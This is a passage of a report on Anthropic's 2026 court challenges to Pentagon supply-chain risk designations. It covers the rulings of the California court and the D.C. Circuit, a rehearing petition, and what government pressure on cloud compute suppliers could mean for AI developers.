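Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 26 March the California court issued a preliminary injunction against the § 3252 designation, and the government appealed (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April left the § 4713 designation in force while Anthropic's challenge continued. Contractors therefore still could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk.

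The D.C. judges described the danger to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". That was a reasonable description of losing military sales, but not of the original ban, under which Anthropic could have lost its main compute suppliers and many other businesses could have lost access to Claude. The narrower order was therefore easier for the government to defend, but it was of little use for cutting off Anthropic's compute.

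In August the California court ruled that the § 3252 designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The judge called the government's record of its reasons "slim". But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judges Katsas and Rao found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that having Claude in its information systems was a national-security risk, whether the department or its contractors put it there.

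The two results are easier to reconcile for compute suppliers than for Anthropic. The September ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems, including those contractors build for it. It does not require Amazon to stop renting chips to Anthropic or prevent Google from selling Claude to a bank. A government has an ordinary interest in choosing what software its military uses, but that interest does not obviously extend to a contractor's unrelated customers.

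The dispute also shows a risk of government power over suppliers. Anthropic had refused to remove two limits on how the military could use its AI; it had not trained a model without permission or failed a safety test. A government that could order every large cloud company to drop a developer could use that power to stop dangerous training, but also to make a developer abandon its own safety rules.

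On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the department skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to a rehearing. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

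The outcome could affect cloud companies directly, because they are contractors too. If Anthropic is right about how far the ruling reaches, the department could threaten to exclude Amazon's or Microsoft's own products from military systems. To protect its defence business, a cloud company might then drop a developer that officials disliked, even without an order to do so.
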